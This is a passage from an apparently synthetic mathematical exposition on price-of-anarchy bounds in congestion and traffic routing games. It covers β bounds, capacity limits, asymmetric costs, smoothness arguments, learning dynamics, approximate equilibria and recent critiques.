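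C(x) ≤ C(y) + n·D/e.

The excess cost per unit of demand is at most n/e at every level of demand. The optimal cost per unit keeps growing with demand, because the load cannot stay small on all n links, so the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost tends to 1.

### The anarchy value α and the assumptions it needed

In 2003 Roughgarden had already bounded the price of anarchy by the anarchy value α, a parameter of the cost functions, and shown that the bound does not depend on the network. Roughgarden and Tardos then extended the result to other congestion games. The value α comes from the planner's solution for demand v on two links like Pigou's, one with cost c and the other with constant cost c(v).

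At equilibrium all the load can use the link with cost c, for a total of v·c(v). The planner leaves a fraction λ there, chosen so that the planner's marginal cost equals the cost of the constant link:

c(λv) + λv·c'(λv) = c(v).

Let μ = c(λv)/c(v). Then the planner's total cost is λμ + 1 − λ times the equilibrium total cost, and α is the supremum of 1/(λμ + 1 − λ) over c and v.

The denominator equals 1 − λ·(1 − μ). With x = λv, the product λ·(1 − μ) is the ratio in the definition of β. If x·c(x) is convex, then x·(c(v) − c(x)) is concave in x and reaches its maximum where the planner's condition holds. So α = 1/(1 − β) whenever α exists. Kliemann (2008) notes in *The Price of Anarchy and Computation of Equilibria* that β is often easier to compute than α.

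The older α bound requires each cost to be differentiable and semi-convex, because its proof uses the first-order test for the planner's optimum. The proof with β requires neither property, because it never uses the optimality of y. For example, the cost 1 − e^(−x) is not semi-convex, so the α bound does not cover it, but it is nonnegative and concave, so β is at most 1/4.

Costs can jump, for instance when a road operator opens a toll gate above a certain load. Correa and colleagues extend the theorem to nondecreasing costs that take the lower value at each jump, by replacing c(v) in the numerator of β with the cost just above load v. Their bound then applies to the allocation that minimises Φ, which is still an equilibrium.

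The extension fails if a cost takes the higher value at a jump. In their counterexample, one unit of load is divided between two links. The first always costs 1. The second costs 1/2 for loads x below 1/2, 2x/3 + 1/3 from 1/2 up to but not including 1, and 4/3 at a load of 1. The minimiser of Φ puts everything on the second link, for a total cost of 4/3. A planner can bring the total arbitrarily close to 3/4 by putting slightly less than half the load there, so the ratio is 16/9, or about 1.78. Even if β is defined more pessimistically, using the values on both sides of each jump, it is only 5/12, which would give a bound of 12/7, or about 1.71.

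### Capacity limits

Standard road-delay formulas give a finite travel time for any load, even loads no real road could carry. Traffic modellers have therefore argued for explicit limits on the load of each link. With such limits, an allocation is an equilibrium if no player has a faster route with spare capacity on every link.

This definition allows very bad equilibria. In an example from Correa and colleagues, one unit of load travels from s to t. The links from s to a and from b to t cost x and have capacity 1/2. The links from a to t and from s to b cost 1, the link from a to b costs 0, and a direct link from s to t costs M. If half the load takes the route s, a, b, t, it fills both limited links, and the other half has to use the direct link. No one on the direct link can switch, since every other route uses a full link. The total cost is (M + 1)/2. If half the load instead takes the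 route s, a, t and the other half takes s, b, t, the result is also an equilibrium, with total cost 3/2. The ratio of the two total costs therefore grows without limit as M increases.

An equilibrium that minimises Φ subject to the limits still has total cost at most 1/(1 − β) times the minimum. The limits leave the feasible set convex, so the first-order condition for minimising Φ is again the inequality C(x) ≤ Σ_e y_e·c_e(x_e), now for every y that respects the limits. The rest of the proof does not change. At least one such equilibrium always exists, and convex optimisation methods can find it efficiently. In the example, it is the good equilibrium whenever M > 2. The argument also works for any other convex restriction on the loads.

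Modellers sometimes replace a hard limit with a delay that rises to infinity as the load approaches capacity. Correa and colleagues show that the ratio can behave differently under this approximation. Suppose two units of load choose between a link with cost 1 and capacity 1, and an unlimited link with cost 2. With the hard limit, one unit uses each link, and the total cost is 3, which is also the minimum.

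If we replace the limit with a cost of 1 + ε/(1 − x) on the restricted link, for a small ε, load moves onto this link until its cost reaches 2, at a load of 1 − ε. The equilibrium total cost is therefore 4. The planner keeps the load slightly lower, at 1 − √ε, and avoids most of the extra delay, so the minimum total cost approaches 3 as ε shrinks. The equilibrium loads converge to those under the hard limit, but the ratio stays near 4/3 because players on the restricted link still face enough delay to make the other link equally attractive.

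### Comparing the equilibrium with an optimum for more demand

For steep costs, 1/(1 − β) can be large or infinite. We can instead bound how much demand must increase before the minimum total cost reaches the equilibrium cost at the original demand, and this bound is always finite. In 2002 Roughgarden and Tardos proved that doubling the demand is enough for any continuous, nondecreasing costs. Chakrabarty reduced the factor to 5/4 for affine costs in selfish routing, and Correa and colleagues obtained 1 + β for every class of costs.

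Let x be an equilibrium, and let z be an optimal allocation when every player population is 1 + β times as large. Dividing all the loads in z by 1 + β gives a feasible allocation for the original demand, so the equilibrium inequality applies to it. Multiplying that inequality by 1 + β gives

(1 + β)·C(x) ≤ Σ_e z_e·c_e(x_e).

The second half of the earlier proof holds for any nonnegative loads, whether or not they meet the original demand. It bounds the right-hand side by C(z) + β·C(x). Subtracting β·C(x) from both sides leaves

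C(x) ≤ C(z).

With capacity limits, the argument works for the equilibrium that minimises Φ, provided the limits for the larger demand are at most 1 + β times the original ones.

Pigou's links show that the factor 1 + β cannot be lower. With cost x^p on the rising link, one unit of load costs 1 at equilibrium. The planner's minimum cost for demand D ≥ 1 is D − β, which equals 1 when D = 1 + β. When p = 100, the equilibrium costs about 18 times the minimum for the same demand, but no more than the minimum for 1.95 times the demand. Most of the extra load can use the constant link, but it costs 1 per unit there, which quickly offsets the planner's saving.

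The result has an equivalent form in terms of faster resources. If ρ = 1 + β and each cost c(x) is replaced with c(x/ρ)/ρ, an equilibrium with the new costs has a total cost no higher than the optimum with the old costs, for the same demand. For a queue with service capacity u and mean delay 1/(u − x), the new delay is 1/(ρu − x), the delay of a queue with capacity ρu. For these queues, β approaches 1 as the load nears capacity, so ρ approaches 2. Doubling every server's capacity and letting users choose for themselves therefore gives a total delay no higher than keeping the old servers and routing the work optimally.

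### Costs that depend on several loads

So far, the cost of a resource has depended only on its own load. But traffic on a main road delays cars at the side roads, and transmissions in one wireless cell interfere with those in the next. In such cases each unit cost is a function c_e(x) of the whole vector of loads. The equilibrium inequality still holds, because an equilibrium still places every player on a cheapest option at the current costs. Correa and colleagues therefore keep the proof and define β by sums over all resources:

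β = sup of Σ_e x_e·[c_e(v) − c_e(x)] / Σ_e v_e·c_e(v).

Suppose costs are monotone, meaning that Σ_e (c_e(v) − c_e(x))·(v_e − x_e) is never negative. Then β is at most 1, so the augmentation result still holds with doubled demand.

The easiest case is symmetric interaction, where an extra unit on resource e raises the cost of resource f by as much as an extra unit on f raises the cost of e. *The Price of Anarchy for Non-atomic Congestion Games with Symmetric Cost Maps* (Chau and Sim, 2003) extended the α bound to symmetric costs. With affine costs c(x) = Gx + b, where b ≥ 0 and G is symmetric and positive semidefinite, the numerator of β is largest at x = v/2, where it equals vᵀGv/4. The bound is again 4/3, so symmetric interaction does not raise the worst case for affine costs.

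Interaction is often asymmetric. A queue at a junction delays the road leading into it more than the road leading out. Perakis, in *User Equilibrium versus System Optimum in Transportation*, measures the asymmetry of an affine cost with a positive definite matrix G. Let S = (G + Gᵀ)/2 be its symmetric part, and let σ be the largest value, over nonzero vectors w, of

(Gw)ᵀS⁻¹(Gw) / wᵀSw.

Perakis writes σ as c². It is 1 for symmetric matrices and greater than 1 for all others. The price of anarchy is at most 4/(4 − σ) if σ ≤ 2 and at most σ if σ > 2. If b = 0, the bound is σ in both cases.

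A short calculation produces all of these bounds. Write ‖w‖² for wᵀSw, so that C(w) = ‖w‖² + bᵀw. By the equilibrium inequality, C(x) ≤ (Gx)ᵀy + bᵀy, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the product (Gx)ᵀy by √σ·‖x‖·‖y‖. For any θ between 0 and 1, this is at most θ·‖x‖² + (σ/4θ)·‖y‖². Since ‖x‖² ≤ C(x),

(1 − θ)·C(x) ≤ (σ/4θ)·‖y‖² + bᵀy.

Choosing θ = σ/4 gives C(x) ≤ C(y)·4/(4 − σ), which is the β bound with β = σ/4. Choosing θ = 1/2 gives C(x) ≤ σ·‖y‖² + 2bᵀy, and the right-hand side is at most σ·C(y) if σ ≥ 2 or b = 0.

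Two parallel links attain the bound σ for costs with no constant terms (b = 0). Link 1 costs x_1 + x_2 and link 2 costs x_2, so load on link 2 slows link 1, but not the reverse. For w = (p, q), the denominator in the definition of σ is p² + pq + q² and the numerator is 4/3 times as large, so σ = 4/3. If one unit of load is split between the links, link 1 always costs 1 and link 2 costs its own load, as in Pigou's example. The total cost is 1 at equilibrium and 3/4 at the minimum, so the ratio is also 4/3. Without the interaction between the links, the matrix would be symmetric, σ would be 1, and the equilibrium would be optimal.

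For nonlinear costs, Perakis replaces G with the matrix of derivatives ∇c(x), takes the largest σ over all feasible loads, and adds a constant A ≥ 1 that limits how much the derivatives can vary. For every direction w, the value of wᵀ∇c(x)w at one feasible load vector is at most A times its value at any other. The bound is 4/(4 − σA) if σA ≤ 2, and σA² − 2(A − 1) otherwise. With A = 1, it reduces to the affine bound.

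The journal version, *The “Price of Anarchy” Under Nonlinear and Asymmetric Costs*, describes the bounds as tight and uses semidefinite optimisation to include matrices that are only positive semidefinite. For particular cost functions, however, A can be a crude measure. If every resource has the separate cost x + x² and loads lie between 0 and 1, the slope varies from 1 to 3, so A = 3 and σ = 1, and the bound is 5, compared with the β bound of 1.626 for quadratic costs.

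Han, Sun and Ang (2014) add the intrinsic cost of the system to the measures of asymmetry and nonlinearity, and their bounds tend to be more accurate. Less is known about how the ratio changes with demand when costs interact, a question that *A convergence analysis of the price of anarchy in atomic congestion games* (2020) leaves for future work.

### Roads shared by regular and autonomous cars

Monotonicity can fail even in a simple model of mixed traffic. Cars with adaptive cruise control can follow each other closely, so they take up less of a road's capacity than regular cars. *The Price of Anarchy for Transportation Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani, 2017) studies roads whose delay is affine in the number of cars of each type. On each road, one type adds up to k times as much delay per car as the other, but all cars on the road have the same delay.

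If one type causes no congestion at all, k is infinite and so is the price of anarchy. Suppose a short road has a delay of 9 times its regular traffic, regardless of how many autonomous cars use it, and a long road always has a delay of 1. With 1/18 of a unit of regular traffic and 1/2 of a unit of autonomous traffic, everyone takes the short road and is delayed by 1/2. The total delay is 5/18. Sending the regular cars over the long road reduces the total to 1/18, a fifth as much. Replacing 9 with a larger number ζ, and the regular traffic with 1/(2ζ), gives a ratio of (ζ + 1)/2.

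For finite k, Lazar and colleagues prove that β is at most k/4. The price of anarchy is therefore at most 4/(4 − k) if k < 4, and the demand factor is at most 1 + k/4 for every k. The price bound is exact at k = 2, as in an example with two roads and one unit each of regular and autonomous cars. Regular cars add k times as much delay as autonomous cars on the top road, and autonomous cars add k times as much as regular cars on the bottom road. If each type uses the road where it causes more delay, both roads have delay k and no one gains by switching. If the two types swap roads, both delays fall to 1, so the ratio is k, which equals the bound when k = 2.

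The β argument gives no price bound for k ≥ 4, but the calculation with θ does. On a road where the less congesting type adds a units of delay per car, let a·P be the congestion delay at equilibrium, let T be the number of cars there, and let t be the number of cars in the alternative allocation. Then P ≤ kT, and the congestion delay in the alternative is at least a·t. Since

P·t ≤ θ·P²/k + (k/4θ)·t² ≤ θ·P·T + (k/4θ)·t²,

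the earlier inequality holds with k in place of σ. Setting θ = 1/2 gives a bound of k for every k ≥ 2, which the two-road example attains. Lazar and colleagues cite measurements that put k at about 2.5, for which the two bounds are 2.67 and 2.5.

### Unequal effects on load and cost

All these proofs assume that a player's use of a resource counts equally towards the load and towards the player's cost. This can fail when one sender transmits the same data to many receivers. A link near the sender carries a single copy, but its delay affects every receiver that depends on it. Kliemann models this with one weight for the load that a choice adds to a resource and another for how much the resource's delay matters to the player. The total cost is then no longer the sum of x_e·c_e(x_e), so the inequality on each resource does not bound the error by a share of the total cost. In this model, equilibria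 of the same game can have different total costs, and the price of anarchy can be arbitrarily high even for a fixed class of cost functions.

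## The smoothness argument and indivisible loads

A player with an indivisible load must move all of it or none, so the first-order reasoning behind the equilibrium inequality does not apply. The player can only compare its present cost with its cost after moving the whole load. Summing these comparisons over all players is enough to bound the price of anarchy. The same proof covers players who randomise, learn from past rounds, or settle for a nearly best choice.

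### Definition and proof

Let x and y be two outcomes of a game, and write C_i(y^i, x^−i) for player i's cost if it alone switches to its part of y while the others stay at x. Roughgarden calls the game (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every pair of outcomes x and y,

Σ_i C_i(y^i, x^−i) ≤ λ·C(y) + μ·C(x).

Each term on the left imagines one player switching alone. The switches never happen together.

Suppose the condition holds with λ > 0 and μ < 1. Let x be an equilibrium and y an outcome with the lowest total cost. Then

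C(x) = Σ_i C_i(x)

≤ Σ_i C_i(y^i, x^−i)

≤ λ·C(y) + μ·C(x).

Only the second line uses equilibrium: no player gains by switching alone to its part of y. The first line is the definition of total cost, and the third is the smoothness condition, which holds whether or not x is an equilibrium. Rearranging gives

C(x) ≤ λ/(1 − μ)·C(y).

Roughgarden calls the lowest value of λ/(1 − μ) that a game allows its robust price of anarchy.

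The β proof for negligible players is a smoothness argument. When a negligible player switches, no load changes, so the unit costs stay at their values under x. The switching costs therefore add up to Σ_e y_e·c_e(x_e), which is at most C(y) + β·C(x) for all loads x and y by the definition of β. The game is therefore (1, β)-smooth, which gives the bound 1/(1 − β).

Other values of λ are sometimes better. If every cost is q_e·x with no constant term, the inequality xy ≤ ½y² + ½x² makes the game with negligible players (½, ½)-smooth, which gives a bound of 1, so the equilibrium is optimal. This choice of λ fails with constant costs, because a resource that costs r at any load and has no load in x adds r·y_e to the left side of the smoothness inequality and λ·r·y_e to the right, so λ must be at least 1.

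In a smoothness argument, each player's alternative strategy is its part of a fixed outcome y. The earlier proof of the bound of m on parallel links is not a smoothness argument, because each player's alternative in that proof depends on the other players' equilibrium loads.

### Indivisible players with affine costs

Let every player count as one indivisible unit, so x_e is the number of players on resource e. A player who switches to its part of y finds at most x_e + 1 players, including itself, on each resource it then uses. Since y_e players use resource e in y, its cost appears in y_e of the terms, and for nondecreasing costs

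Σ_i C_i(y^i, x^−i) ≤ Σ_e y_e·c_e(x_e + 1).

The added 1 is the only difference from the sum for negligible players. With affine costs c_e(x) = q_e·x + r_e, the task is to bound y_e·(x_e + 1). Christodoulou and Koutsoupias found that for all nonnegative integers y and z,

y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)·y² + (1/3)·z².

| y | z | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
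| 1 | 3 | 4 | 4.67 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 9.67 |

Multiplying the inequality by 3 and subtracting the left side from the right leaves 5y² − 3y(z + 1) + z², which is nonnegative for all nonnegative integers y and z. For y = 0 it equals z². For y = 1 it equals (z − 1)(z − 2), which is negative only strictly between 1 and 2, where there are no integers. For y ≥ 2, its minimum over all real z is (11/4)y² − 3y, which is positive. The inequality fails for some fractions. At y = 1 and z = 1.5, for example, the left side is 2.5 and the right side is about 2.42.

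Now take y = y_e and z = x_e and multiply by q_e. The constant term satisfies r_e·y_e ≤ (5/3)·r_e·y_e because r_e is nonnegative. Adding the two and summing over resources gives

Σ_i C_i(y^i, x^−i) ≤ (5/3)·C(y) + (1/3)·C(x).

The game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, so its price of anarchy is at most (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2. Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein proved this bound in 2005, as did Christodoulou and Koutsoupias independently, and both teams found games that attain it. Roughgarden later proved that smoothness gives the exact price of anarchy for congestion games with any given set of cost functions.

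The smoothness condition concerns arbitrary outcomes, so it does not require an equilibrium to exist. This matters when players have unequal indivisible loads, because such games may have no equilibrium without randomisation. Roughgarden points out that all known upper bounds for these games come from smoothness arguments and therefore also hold for randomised equilibria, which every finite game has.

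### Randomised play and learning

In a mixed equilibrium, each player randomises independently, and none can lower its expected cost by switching. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint outcome from a publicly known distribution and privately tells each player its part, and no player then expects to gain by doing something else. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player expects to gain by committing to a fixed option before hearing its part, though it might gain by switching afterwards. Every mixed equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

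Roughgarden illustrates the differences with four players who each choose one of six servers with cost c(x) = x. If they choose four different servers, each has a cost of 1, and this is a pure equilibrium. If each chooses a server uniformly at random, this is a mixed equilibrium. Each player then shares a server with 3/6 other players on average, so each player's expected cost is 1 + 3/6 = 3/2.

The mediator produces a correlated equilibrium by drawing uniformly from the outcomes in which two players share a server and the other two have one each. The expected cost is again 3/2, and a player told to use one server would expect to pay 3/2 on any other. Suppose instead that the servers are numbered 0 to 5 and the mediator draws uniformly from only those outcomes in which the three occupied servers are all even or all odd. A player who commits to a server in advance still expects to pay 3/2,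 so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to use server 2 knows that server 3 is empty and would pay only 1 there.

Roughgarden's extension theorem gives all these kinds of equilibrium the same bound. Let x be the random outcome of a coarse correlated equilibrium and y a fixed outcome with the lowest total cost. Player i could have committed in advance to its part of y, so its expected cost is at most the expected cost of doing that. The smoothness condition holds for every outcome the mediator might draw, so it also holds on average:

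E[C(x)] ≤ Σ_i E[C_i(y^i, x^−i)] ≤ λ·C(y) + μ·E[C(x)].

Hence E[C(x)] ≤ λ/(1 − μ)·C(y). The argument needs each player's alternative to be the same whatever the mediator draws, and y^i is.

The theorem also applies to players who repeat the game and adjust. A player's average regret is its average cost per round minus what the best single option, chosen in hindsight, would have cost it on average. If each of m players has average regret of at most δ, then applying the smoothness condition in every round and averaging gives

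average total cost ≤ [λ·C(y) + m·δ]/(1 − μ).

For indivisible players with affine costs, the right side is (5/2)·C(y) + (3/2)·m·δ. Standard learning algorithms guarantee that regret after T rounds is at most a constant times 1/√T, so the second term goes to zero as T grows. Blum and colleagues, who first studied such bounds, called them the price of total anarchy. The bound holds even if play never converges. For example, the four players could cycle forever through the outcomes of the coarse correlated equilibrium and have no regret.

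According to the review *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), algorithms that eliminate regret against the best single option lead to coarse correlated equilibria, and those that eliminate swap regret lead to correlated equilibria. Swap regret is what a player could have saved by replacing one option with another every time it used the first. Correlated equilibria are also easy to compute with linear programs in two-player games whose Nash equilibria are intractable to compute, which makes these weaker concepts more plausible as predictions.

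This generality can weaken a bound. If every player may use any of several parallel links with affine costs, the price of anarchy for equilibria without randomisation is exactly 4/3. But the six-server game belongs to this class, and its mixed equilibrium has an expected total cost of 6 where the minimum is 4, a ratio of 3/2. A smoothness proof of 4/3 would also apply to that equilibrium, so no such proof can exist. The known proofs rely either on the equilibria minimising a potential function or on inequalities that hold only without randomisation.

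### Approximate equilibria

Drivers may not notice, or may not mind, that another route is slightly faster. Call x an ε-equilibrium if no player's cost is more than 1 + ε times what it would pay after switching alone. In the three-line proof, the second line gains a factor of 1 + ε, and the conclusion becomes

C(x) ≤ (1 + ε)·λ/(1 − μ(1 + ε))·C(y),

provided that μ(1 + ε) is below 1. For indivisible players with affine costs, the factor is (5 + 5ε)/(2 − ε). It rises from 2.5 at ε = 0 to about 2.89 at ε = 0.1, and gives no bound once ε reaches 2. The extension theorem carries over, so the same factor covers approximate coarse correlated equilibria.

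The best λ and μ can depend on ε. *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis, 2008) uses this to derive tight or nearly tight bounds for indivisible and negligible players with linear costs. For negligible players, λ = 1 and μ = 1/4 give 4(1 + ε)/(3 − ε), which is infinite at ε = 3. When ε is at least 1, we can instead take λ = (1 + ε)/2 and μ = 1/(2(1 + ε)). Their product is 1/4, so xy ≤ λy² + μx² still holds, and λ is at least 1, as constant costs require. The bound is then (1 + ε)², which is finite for every such ε.

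These bounds compare an approximate equilibrium with the optimum. Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, instead compare approximate equilibria with the exact equilibrium in games where each player's load is negligible. The comparison shows how much a navigation app could reduce the social cost if drivers accepted slightly slower routes, and how much the same tolerance could increase it.

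Their example joins ten copies of Pigou's two links, with costs x and 1, end to end. At equilibrium, all the traffic uses the rising links and every driver's travel time is 10. If the drivers instead split equally among ten routes, each using the constant link in a different copy, every rising link carries 0.9 and each driver's time is 9 × 0.9 + 1 = 9.1. The fastest route uses only the rising links and takes 9. Every driver is then on a route about 1 percent slower than the fastest, but the trip takes 9 percent less time than at equilibrium.

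For affine costs, a short calculation limits the saving. Let x be the exact equilibrium and w an ε-equilibrium. Keep the loads at x but charge the unit costs at w, and let T be the resulting fall in total cost. Then move the loads to w, and let R be the resulting rise, so that C(w) = C(x) − T + R. Because x is an equilibrium, R is at least

D = Σ_e (w_e − x_e)·(c_e(w_e) − c_e(x_e)).

When the load on a resource falls, an affine cost with a nonnegative constant term falls by no larger a fraction than the load. If the cost falls by a fraction u, the resource therefore contributes u·x_e·c_e(x_e) to T and at least u²·x_e·c_e(x_e) to D. The other resources add nothing positive to T and nothing negative to D. Since the square is a convex function, D is at least T²/C(x) whenever T is positive. With t = T/C(x), this gives

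C(w)/C(x) ≥ 1 − t + t².

If nothing limited t, the lowest value would be 3/4, the reciprocal of the familiar 4/3, at t = 1/2. But at an ε-equilibrium, C(w) is at most 1 + ε times the cost of the loads x at the unit costs of w, so R is at most ε·(C(x) − T). Therefore t² ≤ ε·(1 − t), and for small ε, t is at most about √ε. The chain of ten copies has ε = 1/90 and t = 1/10, so t² = ε·(1 − t), and its saving of 9 percent is the largest possible at that tolerance.

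Cheng and Jiang find the largest increase in cost using a dual optimisation problem. For affine costs and ε up to 1/3, the cost can rise by a factor of 1/(1 − √(ε/(1 + ε))). The table lists values from their formulas beside the bound relative to the optimum.

| ε | Lowest cost relative to exact equilibrium | Highest cost relative to exact equilibrium | Highest cost relative to optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
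| 0.001 | 0.970 | 1.033 | 1.335 |
| 0.01 | 0.914 | 1.110 | 1.351 |
| 0.1 | 0.803 | 1.432 | 1.517 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 2.400 | 2.400 |

For polynomial costs of degree d and small ε, the cost of an ε-equilibrium can be higher or lower than that of the exact equilibrium, and the largest relative difference either way is about √(dε), however many resources and player populations the game has. If nothing limits the steepness of the costs, then for any fixed ε above zero, the cost of an ε-equilibrium can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the exact equilibrium's cost.

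Series-parallel networks with one origin and one destination are less sensitive. If no route has more than h links, the saving is at most hε/(1 + hε) for any nondecreasing costs, and Kleer and Schäfer showed that the increase is at most ε. The chain is a series-parallel network with h = 10, and its saving is large because the chain is long. In networks built on Braess's pattern, changes can be of order √ε even when no route has more than three links.

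### Bad outcomes below the bound

Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) object in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* that a cost guarantee of this kind allows plainly bad behaviour. They offer several examples, some stronger than others.

In one example, m players choose between two identical links with cost c(x) = x, and all of them pick the same link. The total cost is m², twice the minimum of m²/2 for even m, which is within the factor of 5/2. Yet each player has a cost of m, while choosing a link by coin toss would have given it an expected cost of (m + 1)/2, whatever the others did. With ten players, its cost is 10, compared with an expected 5.5 from the coin toss.

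This outcome is not an equilibrium of any kind, because a player who moved to the empty link would incur a cost of 1. The theorem states that every equilibrium costs at most 5/2 times the minimum. It does not state that every outcome below this level is an equilibrium or even sensible. The example is a good reason not to call an outcome "approximately optimal" just because its total cost is below the bound, but it does not contradict the bound on equilibria.

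Players can choose strictly dominated options even in a coarse correlated equilibrium. Suppose two players choose between two links with cost c(x) = x, and each may also pay a fee of 0.4. Paying is strictly dominated, because a player always does better on the same link without the fee. A mediator assigns the players to different links at random and tells both to pay the fee. Each then has a cost of 1.4. A player who instead committed in advance to one link without the fee would have the link to itself half the time and share it otherwise, for an expected cost of 1.5. Following the mediator is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues also construct learning algorithms whose regret vanishes quickly even though every player chooses a strictly dominated option in every round.

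The total cost here is 2.8 against a minimum of 2, well within the bound, but the example shows that players can play unreasonably even when their regret vanishes. The algorithms were designed to produce this behaviour, and players without swap regret would stop paying the fee. Play need not settle down even when swap regret vanishes, though. Piliouras and colleagues describe a game with six players and two options each in which it remains chaotic.

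They also examine the games that attain the ratio of 5/2. In one, three players each have a good option and a bad one. Each player's cost is 2 if all choose the good option and 5 if all choose the bad one. A player who switches alone from the bad outcome still has a cost of 5, so this outcome is an equilibrium, with a ratio of 15/6 = 5/2. But if the other two players switch with probabilities p and q, the expected cost of the bad option is 2(p + q) higher than that of the good one. Switching is therefore strictly better whenever there is any chance that another player will switch, and if players adjust gradually, they move away from the bad outcome from almost every starting point. The bound is still correct and cannot be lowered, but this instability is a good reason not to read 5/2 as a forecast.

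In another example, negligible players learn in steps that are too large. On two identical links with cost x^p, a standard learning rule with a fixed, large step makes the traffic swing back and forth between the links. As the step grows, the average cost approaches 2^p times the minimum. For p = 4 this limit is 16 times the minimum, while the bound for equilibria is 2.15. The extension theorem does not apply, because regret does not vanish. In the extreme case, nearly everyone is on the crowded link and incurs a cost of 1 in every round, while staying on either link would have cost 1 in half the rounds and almost nothing in the rest. Smaller steps avoid the swings, but Piliouras and colleagues argue that players would have to tune their steps to the highest possible cost in the whole system, which independent players cannot know.

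Their last objection is to the requirement that an affine cost have a nonnegative constant term. A machine that needs one second per task and one second to reset between tasks has the cost 2x − 1, which is positive for one or more tasks but has a constant term of −1. If the class includes all affine costs that are positive and increasing from a load of 1 upwards, the price of anarchy is infinite. Suppose two players choose between two links, each of which costs a player η² when used alone and η when shared. If each player picks a link at random, the expected total cost is η + η², while the minimum is 2η². The ratio, (1 + η)/(2η), is 50.5 for η = 0.01 and grows without limit as η approaches 0.

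Piliouras and colleagues treat the sign of the constant as a matter of algebraic representation, because adding the same constant to every outcome leaves the players' incentives unchanged. But requiring a nonnegative constant also limits how steeply a cost can rise, since doubling the load can then at most double the cost. If the constant can be negative, a second user can multiply the cost by 1/η, and the ratio grows without limit for the same reason as in Pigou's example with x^p.

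A particular cost with a negative constant can still have a finite bound. For multiples of 2x − 1 and whole-number loads, the switching cost on a resource is a multiple of y(2x + 1), and

2xy + y ≤ 3y² + ½x² ≤ 3·y(2y − 1) + ½·x(2x − 1).

Games with such costs are therefore (3, ½)-smooth, and their price of anarchy is at most 6.

### Adding up costs across players

Total cost treats a unit of one player's cost as equal to a unit of another's. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, object that game theory provides no such common unit. In the standard theory of choice under risk, multiplying a player's payoffs by any positive number or adding any constant to them leaves the preferences they represent unchanged. These changes do not affect the equilibria, but they can change the ratio of total payoffs, and with it the values of λ and μ.

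In their two-player example, tripling one player's payoffs changes the ratio of the best total to the equilibrium total from 3/2 to 13/8. A prisoner's dilemma produces these ratios. Both players receive 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they both defect, which is the equilibrium. If only one defects, the defector receives 4 and the other player 1. The best total is 6 and the equilibrium total is 4. After the first player's payoffs triple, the equilibrium total is 8 and the best total is 13, now reached when the first player defects alone. With the product of the payoffs instead of the total, the ratio stays at 9/4, because tripling one player's payoffs triples both the best product and the equilibrium product.

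Shilov and colleagues therefore measure welfare by a weighted product,

W(x) = Π_i π_i(x)^(p_i),

where π_i(x) is player i's gain over a baseline outcome and the weights p_i sum to 1. They call a game (Λ, λ)-multiplicatively smooth if, for all outcomes x and y,

Π_i π_i(y^i, x^−i)^(p_i) ≥ (1/Λ)·W(y)^λ·W(x)^(1−λ),

with Λ ≥ 1 and λ between 0 and 1, excluding 0. The exponents on the right sum to 1, so rescaling a player's payoffs multiplies both sides by the same number. At an equilibrium x, no player gains by switching to its part of y, so W(x) is at least the left side. Dividing by W(x)^(1−λ) then gives W(y)/W(x) ≤ Λ^(1/λ).

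The extension to coarse correlated equilibria is narrower than in the additive case. Shilov and colleagues prove it only for λ = 1, and they evaluate the product at the players' expected payoffs. For smaller λ, the argument would require the average of W(x)^(1−λ) to be at least the function's value at the expected payoffs. But the function is concave, so the average is at most that value.

Their main application is a game in which each player puts a load on one resource and receives a payoff that falls with the total load x there, no faster than x^(−p). Suppose player i moves to resource j, the one it uses in y, and let x_j be the current load on j and y_j the load on j in y. After the move the load is at most x_j + y_j, so the player receives at least (1 + x_j/y_j)^(−p) times its payoff in y. If each player is weighted by its share of the total load, the weighted average of 1 + x_j/y_j is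 at most 2, and so is the weighted geometric mean. The game is therefore (2^p, 1)-multiplicatively smooth, and W is at least 1/2^p of its maximum at every coarse correlated equilibrium.

The objection matters less when cost is time or money. The sum of drivers' minutes is a physical quantity, and Shilov and colleagues accept the sum when players' units are comparable. The load-sharing model also uses a common unit, because everyone on a resource has the same cost c_e(x_e) per unit of load. The objection matters more when players value time differently and the costs are meant to measure how much each player minds the delay.

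In that case, the multiplicative version is not yet a full replacement. Shilov and colleagues state it for payoffs and leave a general treatment of costs to future work. When players choose servers with polynomial costs, the envelope calculation does give a bound of 2^p for equilibria without randomisation, which Bilò and colleagues had already proved. The extension to coarse correlated equilibria uses Hölder's inequality, by which a product of averages is at least the average of the products. This helps to show that payoffs are high, but not that costs are low. The product also needs a baseline, which Shilov and colleagues take to be the outcome in which a player receives nothing. A load-sharing game has no such outcome, because players with a fixed demand have to place all of it, so the analyst would have to choose a baseline.

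## Large players who split their load: marginal costs and local smoothness

The price of anarchy can be higher for large players who split their load than for negligible players, even with affine costs, and even though large players, unlike negligible ones, take account of the congestion they cause themselves. In 2005 Roughgarden and, independently, Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses claimed that it could not be higher. The bounds that replaced this claim come from the same equilibrium inequality with one extra term, and for steep costs they are much higher than those for negligible players.

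### A large player that makes room for others

Cominetti and colleagues disproved the claim with a small network in which two kinds of traffic share a link that costs x per unit at load x. One unit of traffic comes from individually negligible players, who can use the shared link or a private link that costs 1.9. A single large player also has one unit to send and can use the shared link or its own private link, which costs 2.8.

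At equilibrium, all the negligible traffic uses the shared link, together with 0.9 units from the large player. The unit cost there is 1.9, so the negligible traffic has no reason to leave. The large player's marginal cost is 1.9 + 0.9 = 2.8, the same as on its private link. The total cost is

1.9·1.9 + 0.1·2.8 = 3.89.

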